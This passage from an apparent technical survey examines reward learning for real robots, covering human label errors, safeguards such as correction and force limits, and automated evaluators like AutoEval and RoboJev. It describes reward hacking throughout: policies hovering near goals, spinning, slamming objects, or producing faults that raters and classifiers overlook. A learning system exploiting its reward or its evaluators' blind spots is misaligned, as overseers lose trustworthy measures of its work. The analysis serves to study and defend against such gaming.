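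The method used by Amin and colleagues depends on accurate labels, but they don't report how often their raters are wrong. The raters judge several aspects of each attempt, and the team combines these judgments into one label. Both the training labels and the reported success rates come from human judgment, so if raters consistently overlook the same flaw, the policy can learn to produce it while the success rate rises.

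A stricter label can remove a specific fault. In one test, the team counted a folded T-shirt as a success only if the collar was centred and faced up, and started the robot from a position where its earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of practice, the new policy succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to practice without human corrections, but an appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reward alone.

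### Safeguards and their blind spots

HIL-SERL and RECAP have similar safeguards, each of which works against some kinds of contamination:

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A simple label for the finished task | Reward for hovering near the goal | A failure that looks like a success |
| A person who stops or corrects the robot | Strange behaviour in plain view | A fault the person can't see |
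| Short training from a good start | Exploits that take long practice to find | Errors the robot already makes often |
| A test with a separate measure | Differences between the reward and that measure | Faults that neither one records |

A robot rewarded only for finishing a task earns nothing by holding its gripper beside a handle. Without demonstrations, though, it may never find its first reward, as HIL-SERL's 0% results show. Penalties for each step, like RECAP's, carry a different risk, because a policy could earn more by failing quickly than by succeeding slowly if the penalty for failure, $C_{\text{fail}}$, were not large enough.

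A person in the room would have noticed a Roomba driving backwards or an arm spinning beside its target. People are less likely to notice small or hidden faults. But someone standing beside a physical robot can look from another angle or pull on the part, which OpenAI's evaluators couldn't do when they misjudged the hovering hand on video.

Short training gives a policy less time to discover an exploit. The memory card policy trained for 32,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of movement, while the simulated arm that learned to spin trained for a million. But even short training can be enough to learn an exploit if the error is already common, as opening the wrong drawer was in *CriticHack*. A person labelling the outcomes would probably have rejected those executions at once.

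A separate measure is most useful when it relies on different evidence from the reward, such as whether a computer boots or a drawer's position in a simulator. But its results apply only to the conditions tested. A classifier and a policy that both work well under laboratory lamps may fail beside a window. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) notes that recent systems in which people correct a robot during reward training, including two successors called ConRFT and HAPO, do not explicitly consider visual robustness.

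The published results don't show which safeguard prevents the most reward hacking. HIL-SERL performed worse without corrections, but possibly because the robot found successful movements less often rather than because it exploited more false rewards. To separate these explanations, a team would have to remove one safeguard at a time and have people check every rewarded attempt.

### Damage that a success label leaves out

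A binary success label is the same for a gentle insertion and a violent one if the card ends up in the same place. Training may favour the violent one if it is faster, because RECAP penalises every step and HIL-SERL discounts later rewards. HIL-SERL's policies took an average of 5.4 seconds per task, compared with 9.6 for imitation. If shoving an object aside saves a second and doesn't change the label, training can reinforce the shoving.

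HIL-SERL limits force outside the reward. For tasks with contact, a controller moves the arm as if a damped spring connected it to the position the policy requests. A distant target would stretch the spring and produce a large force, so the controller caps the distance at $\Delta$. The force from the spring and damper then can't exceed

$$
k_p\Delta + 2k_d\Delta f,
$$

where $k_p$ is the spring's stiffness, $k_d$ its damping and $f$ the controller's frequency. This limit holds even when the reward is wrong. It can't stop a robot from gently pushing a glass off a table, which requires very little force.

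Designers can also count unwanted effects as failures, as Amin and colleagues did for espresso with spills and dropped coffee holders. This works for mistakes that the designers anticipate and the raters notice. It also slows labelling, because a rater who has to look for spills and damage can't judge an attempt from its final image alone.

### The cost of labels as tasks multiply

HIL-SERL's 12 tasks took about 24 hours of training in total. In most tasks, a person was available to correct the robot, and in five, a person also had to reset the scene between attempts. At the same average of two hours per task, 1,000 tasks would take about 2,000 hours, or roughly one working year, not counting the time for demonstrations, classifier data or test trials. This much training per task may be acceptable for a factory with a few fixed jobs, but it is a poor fit for a household robot, which would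 meet new objects and rooms every day.

RECAP's longer tasks require more robot time and human work. One round of box assembly involved 960 attempts of up to ten minutes each, or up to 160 hours of robot time. If a person needed one minute to label each attempt, labeling would take 16 hours. The 360 attempts with corrections also required an expert at the controls.

Liang and colleagues cite this growing effort as the reason to build reward models that work across tasks. They argue that the more strongly a policy optimises against a reward model, the more accurate the model needs to be. The best learned judges are already good enough to filter whole executions, so a team could use one to select data and reserve human labels for training rewards. *CriticHack*'s check before training also needs human labels for only one batch of executions on hardware.

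### Automatic evaluation on real robots

Testing robots, like training them, takes a lot of human labour. One evaluation of a policy called OpenVLA took more than 2,500 attempts and over 100 hours of human work. In *AutoEval*, Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) built robot stations that run such tests with little supervision. After each attempt, a classifier decides whether the robot succeeded, and another policy puts the objects back. If this reset fails repeatedly or a motor can't restart, the system messages a person.

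Setting up a new station takes one to three hours of human effort. The team collects about 1,000 images to fine-tune a vision-language model as the classifier, and about 100 demonstrations to train the reset policy. In one 24-hour run, a station completed about 850 attempts and needed human help three times. The team estimates that the system saves more than 99% of the human time.

To check AutoEval's results, Zhou and colleagues tested six policies on five tasks, such as closing a drawer and folding a cloth. They ran 50 attempts per policy and task with AutoEval and 50 more under human supervision. The two sets of success rates had an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The team also measured ranking errors. For each policy, they took the largest difference in success rate from any policy that AutoEval ranked in the wrong order relative to it, or zero if there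 was none. These differences averaged 1.5 percentage points. A simulation of two of the scenes matched the human-supervised results less closely.

If AutoEval overrated every policy by ten percentage points, the correlation and the rankings would stay the same, so Zhou and colleagues also examined 50 individual attempts at putting a toy eggplant in a sink. AutoEval wrongly counted three as successes, mainly because the reset policy had failed to restore the scene. An eggplant left in the sink can make the next attempt look successful before the robot has done anything. With 50 attempts, the true rate of false successes could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

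Long tests introduced another error. One policy's measured success rate dropped after about eight hours of continuous work. The team attributes the drop to overheated motors and now pauses the robot for 20 minutes every six hours.

AutoEval's success rate also omits some evidence of excess force. When harsh contact causes a motor to fail, the system repeats the attempt and excludes the failed one. That makes sense for comparing how well policies complete a task, but a policy that often slams into the sink can keep a high score. AutoEval separately reports how often motors were reset, so users can still check for this problem.

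The six policies were not trained on AutoEval's scores, so the measured agreement may not hold for a policy that is trained on them. A team that used the classifier as a reward would need another classifier, or people, for the final test.

A judge that works across laboratories would save the effort of building a classifier for each station. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained one on 52,598 recorded executions. It examines ten frames from the main camera, plus the final frame from any others. Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures:

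| Test executions | Number | RoboJev | Same model before robot-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar type of robot | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% |

Robot-specific training improved results on the familiar robot but not elsewhere. A judge that is 78.2% accurate can also make policies seem more alike than they are. If it were equally accurate on successes and failures, policies with true success rates of 90% and 80% would appear to succeed 73% and 67% of the time, shrinking the ten-point difference to less than six points.

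Running the judge on a rented processor costs about $0.19 per 1,000 executions, excluding video processing and other server costs. Price is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but the camera's view may be. One person labelled 200 videos that hobbyists and researchers had shared online and found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. RoboJev correctly labelled 126 of the other 135. To get reliable labels for ambiguous videos like these, a team first needs a better camera position or a sensor on the object, rather than a better judge.
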